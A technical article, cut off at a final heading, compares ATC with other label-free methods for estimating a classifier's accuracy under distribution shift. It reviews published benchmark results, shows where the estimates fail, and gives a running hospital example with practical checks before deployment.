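On RxRx1, AC's error was 1.3 points lower than ATC-MC's, partly by luck. DoC's correction for the gap between mean confidence and accuracy on the source raised the error from 5.21 to 8.44. The networks' source gap must therefore have averaged at least 3.2 points even after temperature scaling, and it happened to offset part of AC's error on the target. ATC and DoC both reproduce the source accuracy, so the gap could not offset their errors in this way. Of the two, ATC had the lower error, by 1.9 points.

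The CivilComments results are harder to explain because the two papers differ so much. Garg and colleagues measured errors of 11.03 for AC and 7.14 for ATC, while Lu and colleagues measured 1.54 and 2.30. Both fine-tuned DistilBERT with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, so training is unlikely to explain the difference.

The likely cause is the choice of target sets. Garg and colleagues computed the error separately for 18 subsets of comments and averaged the results. Lu and colleagues write that they used the official test data of the WILDS benchmark, which probably means a single set containing all the comments.

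Pooling lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose AC is 10 points too high on comments that mention a religion and 10 points too low on an equal number of comments that don't. Its MAE over the two subsets is 10 points, but its error on the combined set is zero. For both AC and ATC, the estimate for a combined set is the average of the estimates for its parts, weighted by size. Pooling can therefore reduce the average error but not increase it, provided that the errors are averaged with the same weights. The errors of DoC, GDE and importance re-weighting are also much smaller in the re-run, as we would expect if pooling is the explanation.

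If this is right, both results can be correct, because AC gives a better estimate than ATC for all the comments together but a worse one for particular groups. The same could happen at hospital B, where an estimate that is accurate for the whole archive may be far off for elderly patients and for children.

AC's low error also means that the networks' mean confidence stayed within about 1.5 points of their accuracy on the combined set. DoC had an even lower error, 0.96. Unlike on RxRx1, averaging was more accurate than ATC here because the networks were well calibrated overall, much as in the earlier example, where AC was exact for a calibrated network and ATC was not.

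### Pretrained networks

Many of the networks in the 2022 experiments were pretrained. Those for ImageNet, FMoW and RxRx1 started from weights trained on ImageNet, and DistilBERT was pretrained on a large collection of text. Garg and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks from scratch, but they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a pretrained DenseNet121 and found that ATC behaved similarly.

*Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind the re-run, tests pretraining more thoroughly. Lu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three kinds of ImageNet-trained network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images. The targets were corrupted versions of the same datasets.

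| Network | CIFAR-10: AC | CIFAR-10: ATC | CIFAR-100: AC | CIFAR-100: ATC | Tiny ImageNet: AC | Tiny ImageNet: ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 10.6 | 3.68 | 11.3 | 3.6 | 12.45 | 4.48 |
| ResNet50 | 6.5 | 3.17 | 11.2 | 3.5 | 13.7 | 3.49 |
| VGG11 | 10.4 | 6.94 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 12.68 | 7.41 |

For the two ResNets, ATC's error is between 2.1 and 3.9 times smaller than AC's, which fits the "2–4×" claim. For VGG11, an older design, it is only 1.5 to 1.9 times smaller. The three kinds of network had similar accuracy on the source data, so no one could have predicted from source accuracy alone that ATC would do worse on VGG11. Lu and colleagues could not explain the difference.

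GDE did far worse than AC in all nine combinations, with average errors between 15.1 and 33.6 points on the three datasets. Lu and colleagues think this is because the two networks GDE compares started from the same pretrained weights. Only the order of the training data differed, so the networks tended to make the same mistakes and disagreed too rarely. This probably also explains GDE's 17.87 points on the Amazon reviews in 2022, where both networks started as the same DistilBERT. The elevenfold improvement over GDE in that row is therefore due more to GDE's weakness than to ATC's strength.

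### Better estimates, but not a better ranking

Lu and colleagues also measured how closely each estimate follows the true error from one target set to the next. One measure is $R^2$, which is 1 when all the points lie on a straight line, whatever its slope and position. An estimator that always reports half the true error would have an $R^2$ of 1 and a large MAE. These are the averages over the three kinds of network:

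| Target data | MAE of AC | MAE of ATC | $R^2$ of AC | $R^2$ of ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 9.2 | 4.6 | 0.828 | 0.769 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 11.4 | 4.5 | 0.898 | 0.873 |
| Tiny ImageNet, corruptions | 12.95 | 5.12 | 0.727 | 0.766 |

ATC's estimates have at most half the error of AC's, but their linear correlation with true accuracy is no stronger. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the target sets, is also similar for the two methods, at 0.971 for AC and 0.942 for ATC on CIFAR-10, and 0.978 for AC and 0.984 for ATC on CIFAR-100.

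Most of ATC's gain on these corruptions therefore comes from a more accurate level of the estimate. AC would probably work about as well for deciding which of ten hospitals the network suits least. But ATC has a clear advantage for deciding whether accuracy at hospital B is above a required 80%, because that decision depends on the level. One could correct AC's level by fitting a line to labeled data from several shifted datasets, as in the regression of Guillory and colleagues. However, the line may not suit a different kind of shift, and hospital B has no such labels.

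Lu and colleagues varied the number of target images from 100 to 10,000 with ResNet50 and found that it made little difference to ATC's error. Chance still matters for a single small dataset, however. If 70% of a large archive scores above the threshold, the share in a random sample of 100 images has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. Average confidence (AC) varies less. If individual confidences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 100 images has a standard deviation of 2 points. ATC does better on small samples only when its reduction in systematic error outweighs the extra noise, as it does when AC is off by 10 points but not when it is off by 2.

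### Why a threshold can beat a mean

In their longer 2023 paper, Lu and colleagues attribute ATC's success to its protection against overconfident outliers. They compare ATC to the median, because a few extreme values affect the median much less than they affect the mean.

The comparison is misleading because confidence can't exceed 1. In a set of 1,000 images, an error with confidence 0.99 adds 0.099 points to AC's estimate. Its confidence is above the threshold, so it adds 0.1 points to ATC's estimate. A threshold therefore doesn't reduce the effect of a very confident error, and a few such errors could not produce a gap of 5 or 10 points.

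The difference comes from predictions of middling confidence, which ATC counts as whole errors once they fall below the threshold and AC counts only as fractions of one. The following example has many classes and a threshold of 0.80:

| | Share above 0.80 | Mean confidence above | Mean confidence below | AC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 90% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 90% | 90% |
| Target | 60% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 81% | 60% |

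Both methods correctly give 90% on the source. On the target, AC predicts 81% and ATC predicts 60%, and we can't tell from the scores alone which is right. If the network is still calibrated both above and below the threshold, its accuracy is 81% and ATC is 21 points too low. If it is overconfident and correctly classifies 85% of the images above the threshold and 25% of those below it, its accuracy is 61%, so ATC is 1 point too low and AC is 20 points too high.

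ATC therefore does better when accuracy falls much faster than confidence, which is common in practice. On the corrupted images, AC was off by about 10 points even after temperature scaling, and it tends to overestimate accuracy. ATC reacts more strongly to a fall in confidence, so its estimates are usually closer in such cases. But its threshold doesn't reflect how overconfident the network has become on the target, so ATC can react too strongly or too weakly.

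The confidence distributions that Lu and colleagues plotted are consistent with this. Thresholding gave larger and more accurate error estimates than averaging when the confidences on the target were widely spread, but the two methods gave similar estimates when nearly all the confidences were close to 1. Even on targets where a network was mostly wrong, a fair number of its predictions had a confidence close to 1, and confident errors make both methods underestimate the error.

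### Comparisons from 2026

The results so far are from 2022 and 2023, and newer comparisons partly qualify them. Li and colleagues compared the methods on two-dimensional heart images with synthetic shifts. With maximum confidence as the score, the performance estimates had an average error of 15.1 points for unadjusted averaging, 14.4 for DoC, 9.8 for averaging after temperature scaling and 3.2 for ATC. ATC's error was about a third of the best averaging method's, an improvement similar to those on corrupted photographs.

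The gain shrank when Li and colleagues fitted the adjustments separately for each class. Averaging with one temperature per class had an error of 4.4 points, compared with 3.1 for ATC with one threshold per class. Much of ATC's lead on these images therefore came from comparing it with an averaging method that used a single temperature for very different classes. With energy as the score and no per-class fitting, ATC had an error of 18.8 points, the same as averaging after temperature scaling, while DoC had an error of 13.5.

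*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) compares a new estimator with AC, both versions of ATC and several other methods on 18 datasets. The new estimator combines the predictions of the network being tested with those of CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and their captions. It had the lowest average error, 6.53 points, and came first on 6 of the 18. COTT, the thresholded version of Lu and colleagues' optimal-transport method, was second with an average error of 6.72. ATC beats simple averaging in most tests, but both of its versions had a higher average error here than these two newer methods.

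CLIP is part of the estimator in that experiment, not the classifier being evaluated, so the results don't show how well ATC works for CLIP itself. Evidence on language models is also limited, because the only one in the comparisons of AC and ATC described here is DistilBERT, a small model from 2019 that Garg, Lu and their colleagues fine-tuned for one task at a time. With DistilBERT, ATC did modestly better than AC on the Amazon reviews. In the two CivilComments experiments, it did better than AC in one and worse in the other. We can infer little from these results about a large general-purpose model that answers in text and states its own confidence, especially if that confidence takes only a few distinct values.

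## Shifts on which the estimate fails

On corrupted photographs, the number of wrong predictions above the threshold usually stayed close enough to the number of correct predictions below it that ATC's estimates were off by about five percentage points or less on average. Some other shifts increase one of these numbers much more than the other, and the estimate can then be off by 20 points or, in the worst cases, about 90.

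### New subtypes of familiar classes

In Garg and colleagues' experiments, ATC did worst on the BREEDS datasets. These merge ImageNet's classes into broader ones to test a network on subtypes it never saw in training. For example, a network might learn "dog" from terriers and spaniels, then be tested on huskies. Each of the four datasets covers a different part of ImageNet's class hierarchy, and the number in its name is the number of broad classes.

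Garg and colleagues tested each network on new images of the subtypes in its training data, and separately on images of subtypes that were not in that data. Each test used 99 target sets, with the same corruptions and natural shifts as in the ImageNet experiments, so the difference between the two results shows how much the unseen subtypes add to the error from the other shifts. The networks were not pretrained, because pretraining on ImageNet would have included the subtypes that were supposed to be new.

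The table gives the MAE in percentage points for DenseNet121 after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | AC, seen subtypes | AC, unseen subtypes | ATC-NE, seen subtypes | ATC-NE, unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 10.88 | 21.64 | 4.19 | 6.63 |
| ENTITY-30 | 14.30 | 26.27 | 7.64 | 10.57 |
| LIVING-17 | 10.46 | 26.11 | 4.21 | 11.39 |
| NONLIVING-26 | 16.14 | 29.87 | 10.26 | 18.26 |

Unseen subtypes add between 2.4 and 8.0 points to ATC-NE's error and between 10.8 and 15.7 points to AC's. ATC is still more accurate than AC, but an average error of 18 points is too large for most decisions. A network that is right 60% of the time could easily get an estimate of 78%. The results for ResNet50 are similar, and ATC-NE's errors on unseen subtypes range from 9.9 to 15.7 points.

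Even on seen subtypes, the error on NONLIVING-26 is 10.26 points, more than twice ATC-NE's error on corrupted ImageNet. Garg and colleagues describe the errors on seen subtypes as comparable to those on their other datasets, which is fair only for ENTITY-13 and LIVING-17.

The size of the effect also varies between experiments. When Lu and colleagues repeated the tests with their own ResNet50 networks, unseen subtypes raised ATC-NE's error from 9.69 to 16.56 points on NONLIVING-26 and from 7.23 to 9.49 on ENTITY-13. On ENTITY-30, ATC-NE's error fell slightly, from 9.08 to 8.57, while ATC-MC's rose from 8.19 to 13.46.

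On an unseen subtype, errors with scores above the threshold can outnumber correct predictions with scores below it. For example, if the network labels 30% of huskies as wolves with scores above the threshold, and correctly labels another 10% as dogs with scores below it, ATC overestimates the accuracy on huskies by 20 points. The source data contain no huskies, so neither percentage could have affected the threshold.

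A further experiment by Garg and colleagues suggests that unseen subtypes change the relationship between confidence and accuracy. They fitted a line that predicted true accuracy from DoC's estimate on labeled target sets with seen subtypes, then applied it to target sets with unseen subtypes. The line predicted accuracy poorly on the second group, although it should have worked well if the relationship were the same in both.

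| MAE on unseen subtypes | ENTITY-13 | ENTITY-30 | LIVING-17 | NONLIVING-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoC | 22.18 | 24.71 | 24.32 | 29.91 |
| DoC with the fitted line | 8.63 | 12.28 | 13.65 | 18.13 |
| ATC-MC | 8.01 | 10.21 | 10.07 | 19.37 |

The fitted line greatly reduced DoC's error, to between 8.6 and 18.1 points. ATC-MC, which used no target labels, did better on three of the four datasets. According to the caption to these results, it did better on all four, but the fitted line was 1.2 points better on NONLIVING-26.

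These averages don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. Lu and colleagues plotted estimated error against true error for each target set and found that both AC and ATC often underestimated the error. On some NONLIVING-26 target sets, the true error was close to 100%, but ATC estimated about 10% because roughly nine in ten scores were above the threshold.

### Collapse onto a few predicted classes

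Guessing at random among 26 equally common classes would be right about 4% of the time, so a network with an error close to 100% has learned nothing useful about the target images. One way for it to stay confident is to assign almost every image to the same few classes. Lu and colleagues measure this kind of failure with pseudo-label shift, the distance between predicted and true class proportions. They define it as the cost of turning one set of labels into the other, where changing a label costs 1 and keeping it costs nothing. If $\hat\pi_k$ is the predicted share of class $k$ and $\pi_k$ is its true share, the cheapest way to do this costs

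$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\hat\pi_k - \pi_k| .$$

If a network assigns every image to one of 26 equally common classes, $d$ is 25/26, or 96%.

The true error rate can't be smaller than $d$, because $d$ is the smallest fraction of predictions that must change for the predicted class proportions to match the true ones, and correcting every wrong prediction would make them match. Lu and colleagues stated this bound in 2023, before Zang and colleagues applied it to radar. But the bound can be very loose. If cats and dogs are equally common, a network that mistakes every cat for a dog and every dog for a cat has a pseudo-label shift of zero, although all its predictions are wrong.

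On the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Lu and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between pseudo-label shift and miscalibration, which, as they define it, equals AC's estimation error. AC therefore did worse as the predicted proportions moved away from the true ones. They found a similar correlation for GDE's error, and Zang and colleagues later found one for AC on radar data.

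We would expect some correlation from the bound alone. If pseudo-label shift rises from 10% to 60%, the true error must be at least 60%, so any estimator that still predicts 20% error is off by at least 40 points. The correlation therefore shows that AC's and GDE's estimates rose too slowly as the networks failed, but not that the change in proportions caused the miscalibration.

Lu and colleagues conclude that ATC will also become less accurate, because they count it among the methods that depend on calibration. They plotted the errors of AC, GDE and their own two methods against pseudo-label shift, but not ATC's. Their conclusion does not necessarily follow, since ATC was exact in the spurious-feature model even though the confidences were badly miscalibrated. ATC's estimate also responds more strongly than AC's when confidence falls, so its error may grow more slowly.

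But ATC can't detect when the network confidently predicts one class too often, because it uses only the scores and not the predicted classes. Suppose hospital B's scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudy, so the network classifies 80% of the images as pneumonia when only 10% show it. The pseudo-label shift is 70 points, so at least 70% of the predictions are wrong. If three-quarters of the scores reach the threshold, ATC estimates an error of 25%, which is at least 45 points too low.

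### Changed class proportions

Under label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so the rates of both kinds of mistake within each class do too. The classes therefore behave like the earlier groups of standing and bedridden patients. ATC's bias is $\sum_k \pi_k b_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the target and $b_k$ is the imbalance between the two kinds of mistake in that class.

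Suppose the source has two equally common classes, with imbalances of +0.05 and −0.05. Weighted by class frequency, they sum to 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0, as ATC's threshold requires. If the target contains 90% of the first class and 10% of the second, the sum is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the estimate is 4 percentage points too high. If the proportions are reversed, it is 4 points too low.

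The bias cannot exceed the largest imbalance of any class, which is 5 points here. If every class is balanced on its own, label shift causes no bias. This is why ATC was exact in the earlier example, where the two classes were normal distributions that mirrored each other across the boundary.

A class that is rare in the source can have a much larger imbalance. If only 5% of hospital A's patients have pneumonia, an imbalance of +19 points among them is enough to offset an imbalance of −1 point among the healthy patients. An imbalance of +19 would arise if the network confidently called 22% of the pneumonia cases healthy and correctly identified another 3% with scores below the threshold. Here is what happens as pneumonia becomes more or less common:

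| Share of patients with pneumonia | Bias of ATC's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 points too low |
| 5% (source) | none |
| 20% | 3.0 points too high |
| 50% | 9.0 points too high |

An outbreak therefore makes ATC overestimate accuracy in this example, because the additional patients have pneumonia, the class on which the network makes confident errors. If the network instead tended to classify pneumonia correctly but with low confidence, an outbreak would make ATC underestimate accuracy.

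The bias was small when Lu and colleagues resampled target images to change the class proportions slightly. In a 2025 study, Moreo varied the proportions much more. For each of ten two-class tabular datasets, he drew 100 test samples of 250 examples, choosing each sample's share of positive examples at random between 0% and 100%. A classifier trained on balanced data could therefore be tested on a sample that was almost entirely positive.

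In the example with imbalances of +0.05 and −0.05, ATC's bias under this protocol would range from −5 to +5 points and average 2.5 points in absolute value. Sampling noise would be about as large. If the threshold puts 20% of the examples on the wrong side, the difference between ATC's estimate and the true accuracy has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points on a sample of 250. A single sample that small can't show whether ATC is biased, but the average over many samples with similar proportions can.

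Moreo also turned ATC into a calibration method. His procedure sorts the target examples into six bins by predicted probability and uses ATC to estimate the accuracy in each bin. It then smooths these estimates and uses them to correct the probabilities. With logistic regression as the classifier, the ATC version had a larger calibration error than the DoC version on seven of the ten datasets and a smaller one on the other three.

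These results concern calibration within bins, not the accuracy of the whole target set, and ATC is badly suited to estimating accuracy within a bin. All the predictions in a bin have similar confidence, so most bins lie entirely above or below the threshold, and ATC estimates their accuracy as 100% or 0%. The same thing would happen if hospital B used ATC only on the images the network was unsure about. If all these images scored below the threshold, the estimate would be 0%, even if the network had classified 60% of them correctly.

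Under label shift, the source data contain more useful information than ATC uses. LEAP, a method by Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, estimates the target's class proportions and then solves a system of linear equations for the number of examples with each combination of true and predicted class. Moreo includes LEAP in his comparison and writes that it has done well under label shift, but that nobody had tested it under covariate shift before.

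### A growing share of unfamiliar inputs

For covariate shift, Moreo uses film reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. He trains a classifier on one collection to tell positive reviews from negative ones, then builds 100 test sets of 250 reviews each. The first set contains only reviews from that same collection, and the share of reviews from a second collection rises in equal steps until the last set contains nothing else.

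This shift only loosely fits the definition of covariate shift. The wording of a review probably indicates praise or complaint in much the same way on each site. But the usual definition also requires every kind of target input to occur in the source, and a training set of film reviews contains few or no reviews of plumbers.

The design makes ATC's bias easy to predict. Suppose ATC is exact on the source collection and overestimates accuracy on the other collection by $b$ points. If a share $\lambda$ of the reviews comes from the other collection, ATC's expected bias is $\lambda b$. With $b = 12$, the estimate is 3 points too high when a quarter of the reviews come from the other collection and 12 points too high when all of them do. The average bias over the whole series would be 6 points, half the error a user would face after moving completely to the other site.

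The size of $b$ may also depend on which collection is the source. Moreo found that a standard calibration method fitted on source data did worst when the source was Yelp and the target was film reviews. It did better in the opposite direction, and he thinks this may be because Yelp reviews are easier to classify. His result is about calibration, but the same asymmetry could affect ATC. If it does, a small error in moving from film reviews to business reviews is little evidence that the error would be small in the other direction.

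The same gradual change can make the estimate too low, as in the earlier example, where harder images became more common but the confidences remained correct. The estimate's error under covariate shift therefore has no typical direction. It depends on how many of the newly common inputs are misclassified with high confidence and how many are classified correctly with low confidence.

### Changed sensing conditions

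A change of scanner, camera or weather can alter the inputs in every class at once. Zang and colleagues tested ATC on such a shift, using radar recordings of the sea. The classifier must decide whether the echo from a small patch of water contains a target, such as a ship, or only *clutter*, the reflections from the waves. Clutter changes with the wind and waves, so a detector trained in calm water may fail in rough water.

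The recordings come from a coastal radar at Yantai in China, which observed two steel buoys and passing cargo ships over four days in November 2022. The sea ranged from fairly calm to rough. The researchers took 71 hourly recordings, each 65.5 seconds long, and added echoes from a simulated target to them. They trained eight neural networks, two for each of four sea states, with each network trained on a single recording. The other 70 recordings served as its target sets, giving 560 estimates for each method.

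Most of the target sets had low error rates, so an ordinary average would have revealed little about the cases in which a detector had failed. Zang and colleagues therefore used a balanced MAE. They divided the target sets into intervals by true error rate, calculated the MAE in each, and averaged the results with equal weight. If ATC is off by 2 points on 90 target sets with low error rates and by 50 points on 10 sets with high ones, the ordinary MAE is 6.8 points, but the balanced MAE over the two intervals is 26.

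The table gives the balanced MAE in percentage points. With two classes, the network only has to distinguish targets from clutter, but with more classes it must also identify the type of target.

| Number of classes | AC | ATC-MC | ATC-NE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.17 | 27.09 | 27.09 |
| 3 | 35.81 | 29.48 | 28.79 |
| 4 | 36.96 | 30.42 | 29.09 |
| 5 | 38.28 | 31.82 | 31.41 |

These figures are not comparable with the ordinary MAEs from other experiments, and they don't mean that ATC is typically off by 30 points. But ATC's advantage over AC is much smaller here. ATC-NE's balanced error is only 16% to 21% lower than AC's, whereas on corrupted photographs its ordinary error was often less than half of AC's.

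Both methods did worst where the detectors did worst. ATC's estimation error increased with the true error rate, and ATC greatly underestimated the error on target sets where a detector had failed badly, which is where an operator most needs a warning. An estimator that is accurate when the detector works well but too optimistic when it fails could seem reliable for months.

The radar experiments also compare ATC with pseudo-label shift, which the CIFAR experiments do not. As the number of classes increased, many of ATC-MC's error estimates fell below half of the pseudo-label shift, and therefore below half of the true error, which is at least as large as the shift. Zang and colleagues got much smaller balanced errors, between 2.2 and 9.5 points, with two methods that compare the network's outputs with the class proportions in the training data and assume that those proportions stay roughly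 the same.

This was a severe test, because each detector learned from part of a single recording. The source examples used to set ATC's threshold came from the same 65.5 seconds, so they reflected only one state of the sea. A detector trained on recordings from several days of varied weather would probably encounter fewer unfamiliar conditions, and ATC might do better with it.

Results from medical imaging are mixed too. In the segmentation tests by Li and colleagues, ATC's error on brain lesion images from other scanners was almost eight times its error on prostate scans from other institutions. Hospital B therefore can't tell how far to trust the estimate just from knowing that its scanner is different.

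### Inputs far from the training data

Networks tend to be less confident on inputs unlike their training data. When unfamiliar images get low scores, ATC counts them as errors, often correctly.

Some images have no correct answer among the network's classes. If hospital B's archive of chest X-rays also contains knee X-rays, the network still labels each of them "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". If we count all these predictions as wrong, there are no correct predictions below the threshold to offset the errors above it, so these images can only bias ATC's estimate upward. If they make up 20% of the archive and 40% of them score above the threshold, they add 8 percentage points to the bias.

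When unfamiliar images do belong to one of the classes, ATC can either overestimate or underestimate the network's accuracy. It underestimates accuracy if, for example, the network recognizes pneumonia correctly on an unusual type of scan but with low confidence.

### Deliberately perturbed inputs

An attacker can make small changes to an input that cause a network to misclassify it. Whether ATC detects the error depends on the network's confidence in the wrong class. If the attacker stops as soon as the predicted class changes, a two-class network's confidence will be only slightly above one half, and ATC will usually count the prediction as an error. If the attacker continues until the confidence is above ATC's threshold, ATC will count the prediction as correct. With enough control over the inputs, an attacker could bring the true accuracy close to zero while ATC's estimate stayed close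 to 100%.

An attacker could also do the opposite, lowering ATC's estimate without changing the true accuracy, by making the network less confident in the same predictions. Garg and colleagues tested random and natural changes to images, such as noise and fog, but no deliberate attacks, so their results are not evidence that ATC is reliable when someone has a motive to manipulate its estimate.

The table lists the direction of ATC's error for each of these shifts and the evidence for it.

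| Shift | ATC's estimate of accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen subtypes of a class | Often too high | MAE of 6.6 to 18.3 points for ATC-NE in the tests by Garg and colleagues; estimated error near 10% with true error near 100% on some sets plotted by Lu and colleagues |
| Confident collapse onto a few classes | Too high whenever the estimated error is below the pseudo-label shift | Proof of the lower bound; radar plots by Zang and colleagues |
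| Changed class proportions | Too high or too low, depending on which class becomes more common | Calculation: 4 points too high after a move from 50/50 to 90/10 with imbalances of +0.05 and −0.05 |
| More hard inputs, confidences still correct | Too low | Calculation: 50% estimated, 62.5% true |
| Growing share of inputs from another collection | Either direction, in proportion to the share | Calculation based on the test design of Moreo |
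| Changed radar clutter | Too high where the detector does badly | Balanced MAE of 27.1 to 31.8 points measured by Zang and colleagues |
| Inputs that belong to none of the classes | Too high | Follows from the formula for ATC's error; no measurement |
| Deliberately perturbed inputs | Whichever direction the attacker chooses | Reasoning only; no measurement |

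## Checking an estimate before relying on it

Suppose hospital B will use the network only if it is at least 80% accurate, and ATC estimates its accuracy at 85% from 2,000 labeled source images and 10,000 unlabeled target images. The hospital can deploy the network, reject it, or pay radiologists to label some of the images. Several cheap checks can show that the estimate is wrong, but confirming that it is about right requires labeled images from hospital B.

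### Sampling error

Another 2,000 images from hospital A would have given a slightly different threshold, and another 10,000 from hospital B a slightly different share above it. Resampling, also called the bootstrap, measures how much the estimate varies for these two reasons:

1. Draw 2,000 source examples at random from the original 2,000, with replacement. Keep each score together with the record of whether the prediction was right.
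2. Refit the temperature, if there is one, and recompute the threshold.
3. Draw 10,000 target examples with replacement and compute the share whose score reaches the new threshold.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

If some patients have several images, the draws should resample patients instead of images. *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021) resamples labeled and unlabeled data together in a similar way to estimate how common a class is under label shift. It also retrains the classifier each time, which would be a mistake here because hospital B is asking about one fixed network. For the related task of explaining a drop in performance after a shift, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) recommends the ordinary bootstrap for routine use. The ordinary bootstrap's intervals were similar to those from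 a variant with a stronger theoretical justification.

Resampling only the target data gives an interval that is much too narrow, because the threshold also varies with the source sample. With 10,000 target images, the share above a fixed threshold has a standard deviation of 0.36 points, so the interval would run from 84.3% to 85.7%. Suppose 12% of A's images fall on the wrong side of the threshold, and scores close to it are twice as common at B as at A. The source sample then adds a standard deviation of about $2\sqrt{0.12/2000}$, or 1.5 points, and the full interval is roughly 82% to 88%.

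This interval accounts only for chance variation from sampling. Every resampled threshold is fitted to hospital A, so if B needs a very different one, none of the 1,000 repetitions will come near it. More data make the interval narrower but don't move it toward the true accuracy. In the earlier example of a calibrated network on harder images, a million images from each hospital would only give a narrow interval around ATC's wrong estimate of 50%. The bootstrap also fails if the network made no errors on the source sample, because every resample then has no errors either.

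*Suitability Filter* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to decide whether a network is suitable for the new data. It combines several signals to estimate how likely each prediction is to be correct, then tests whether estimated accuracy on the new data is lower than on the test data by more than a margin chosen in advance. Fixing the margin first is good practice with ATC too, because it is tempting to relax a requirement after seeing the estimate. But the test has the same weakness as the interval, since an unsuitable network can pass with a very small p-value if the estimates are biased.

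### Predicted and expected class proportions

The next check needs only the predicted classes and some knowledge of the true class proportions. Suppose half of hospital B's patients have pneumonia, but the network predicts pneumonia for 80% of the images. At most 50 of every 80 pneumonia predictions can be correct, so the network is wrong on at least 30% of all images. This minimum is the pseudo-label shift.

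Hospital B must reject any ATC error estimate below 30%, such as 10%, however narrow its interval.

With two classes, the proportions also limit how bad the network can be. At most 50 of the 80 pneumonia predictions can be wrong, because only 50 patients are healthy, and at most all 20 of the others. The accuracy must therefore be between 30% and 70%. In general, if $\pi$ is the true share of one class and $\hat\pi$ is the predicted share,

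$$|\pi + \hat\pi - 1| \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - |\pi - \hat\pi| .$$

This range is narrow when a class is rare. If 5% of patients have pneumonia and the network predicts it for 7%, the accuracy must be between 88% and 98%, so an ATC estimate of 85% would be too low. At 88% accuracy, the network would miss every case of pneumonia, which is a good reason not to judge it by accuracy alone.

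Calculating either limit requires the true proportions in the target data, which the images alone do not provide. Hospital B might get them from laboratory tests or discharge records. If it knows only that between 40% and 60% of its patients have pneumonia, it should use the value closest to the predicted proportion. If the classifier predicts pneumonia for 80% of patients, that value is 60%, so at least 20% of the predictions are wrong.

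If hospital A's proportions are used instead, a mismatch suggests that the network is making errors but doesn't prove it, because an outbreak could produce the same mismatch even if the network worked perfectly. Li and colleagues recommend manual review when the estimated class proportions differ substantially from those in the source data. That is sensible, but a mismatch doesn't refute ATC's estimate, and a match doesn't confirm it either, since errors in opposite directions can cancel.

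### A rehearsal on labeled data

If Hospital A has labeled images that differ from the source data, perhaps from a partner hospital or a later year, it can test ATC by estimating accuracy without using these labels and then comparing the estimate with the true accuracy. It should fix the score, temperature and threshold beforehand. Otherwise, it may choose the version that happens to do best on these images, and the error measured there will be misleadingly small.

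It is useful to record whether each dataset's estimate was too high or too low, since the largest overestimate matters more for a deployment decision than the average error. Assuming that accuracy hasn't changed is a useful baseline, and Moreo includes it in his experiments. In his plots of error against the strength of the shift, most methods did better than this baseline, but one variant of LEAP, the class-proportion method, became steadily less reliable as the shift grew. DoC did very well in his tests, so it is worth including in a rehearsal too, even though ATC usually beat it on images.

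If no other labeled datasets are available, one can blur the source images, add noise or change their contrast. This takes little effort, but 95 corrupted versions of one test set are much weaker evidence than data from 95 hospitals. The corrupted versions all show the same patients, none of whom has a form of the disease that is missing from the source data.

A successful rehearsal shows that the threshold can still work under shifts like those rehearsed, but a handful of successes leaves a lot of doubt even about those shifts. Suppose ATC's estimate is within 3 percentage points of the true accuracy at all eight partner hospitals. Even if hospital B were a random draw from the same population of hospitals, the chance of a larger error there could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

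The rehearsal may be a poor guide to a different kind of shift. On LIVING-17, a team that rehearsed on familiar subtypes would have seen almost three times the average error on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues give two conditions that are easy to overlook: the labels should mean the same thing at both hospitals, and the patients should come from similar populations. If radiologists at B diagnose pneumonia by stricter criteria, the network's accuracy changes even if the images and scores don't, and no rehearsal with A's labels would reveal the change.

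A failed rehearsal is more informative than a successful one. If ATC's estimate was 12 points too high at a partner hospital with the same scanner as B, there is little reason to trust ATC at B. Subtracting 12 points from the estimate for B is risky because the correction may not carry over, as happened with the line fitted to DoC's estimates on the BREEDS data.

### Comparison with other estimators

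AC requires no extra computation, and it is worth investigating a large gap between AC and ATC, or a gap between ATC with maximum confidence and ATC with negative entropy. Agreement among these estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because they all rely on the same output probabilities. If a new scanner makes the network wrong but still confident, all of these estimates stay high.

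Using a second network doesn't necessarily help. GDE compares two networks' predictions instead of using confidences, but its estimates also got worse as pseudo-label shift increased in tests by Lu and colleagues.

A more useful comparison is with an estimator that uses other information. Confidence optimal transport (COT), from Lu and colleagues, assigns the images to classes in the source proportions so that the average distance between an image's output probabilities and its assigned class is as small as possible. This average is its error estimate. Suppose the source classes are equally common and the network predicts pneumonia for 80 of 100 target images, with a confidence of 0.95 in every prediction. AC estimates an error of 5%, and ATC with a threshold of 0.75 estimates zero. COT must assign 30 of the images predicted as pneumonia to the healthy class, each at a distance of 0.95. The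 other 70 images each have a distance of 0.05, so COT estimates an error of 32%.

COT's estimate is a big improvement if the true class proportions are still equal, but it is the bad one if 80% of the patients really do have pneumonia and the network is nearly always right. On the CivilComments data, the thresholded version of COT had an average error of 4.7 points, twice ATC's, which Lu and colleagues attribute to a change in class proportions. On radar data, where the proportions stayed the same, Zang and colleagues found that a similar estimator was usually within 10 points of the true error and did not clearly get worse as pseudo-label shift increased.

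The two methods therefore fail for different reasons, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between ATC and AC. When they disagree, it matters whether the class proportions have changed, and hospital B may have records that show this.

### A small labeled sample

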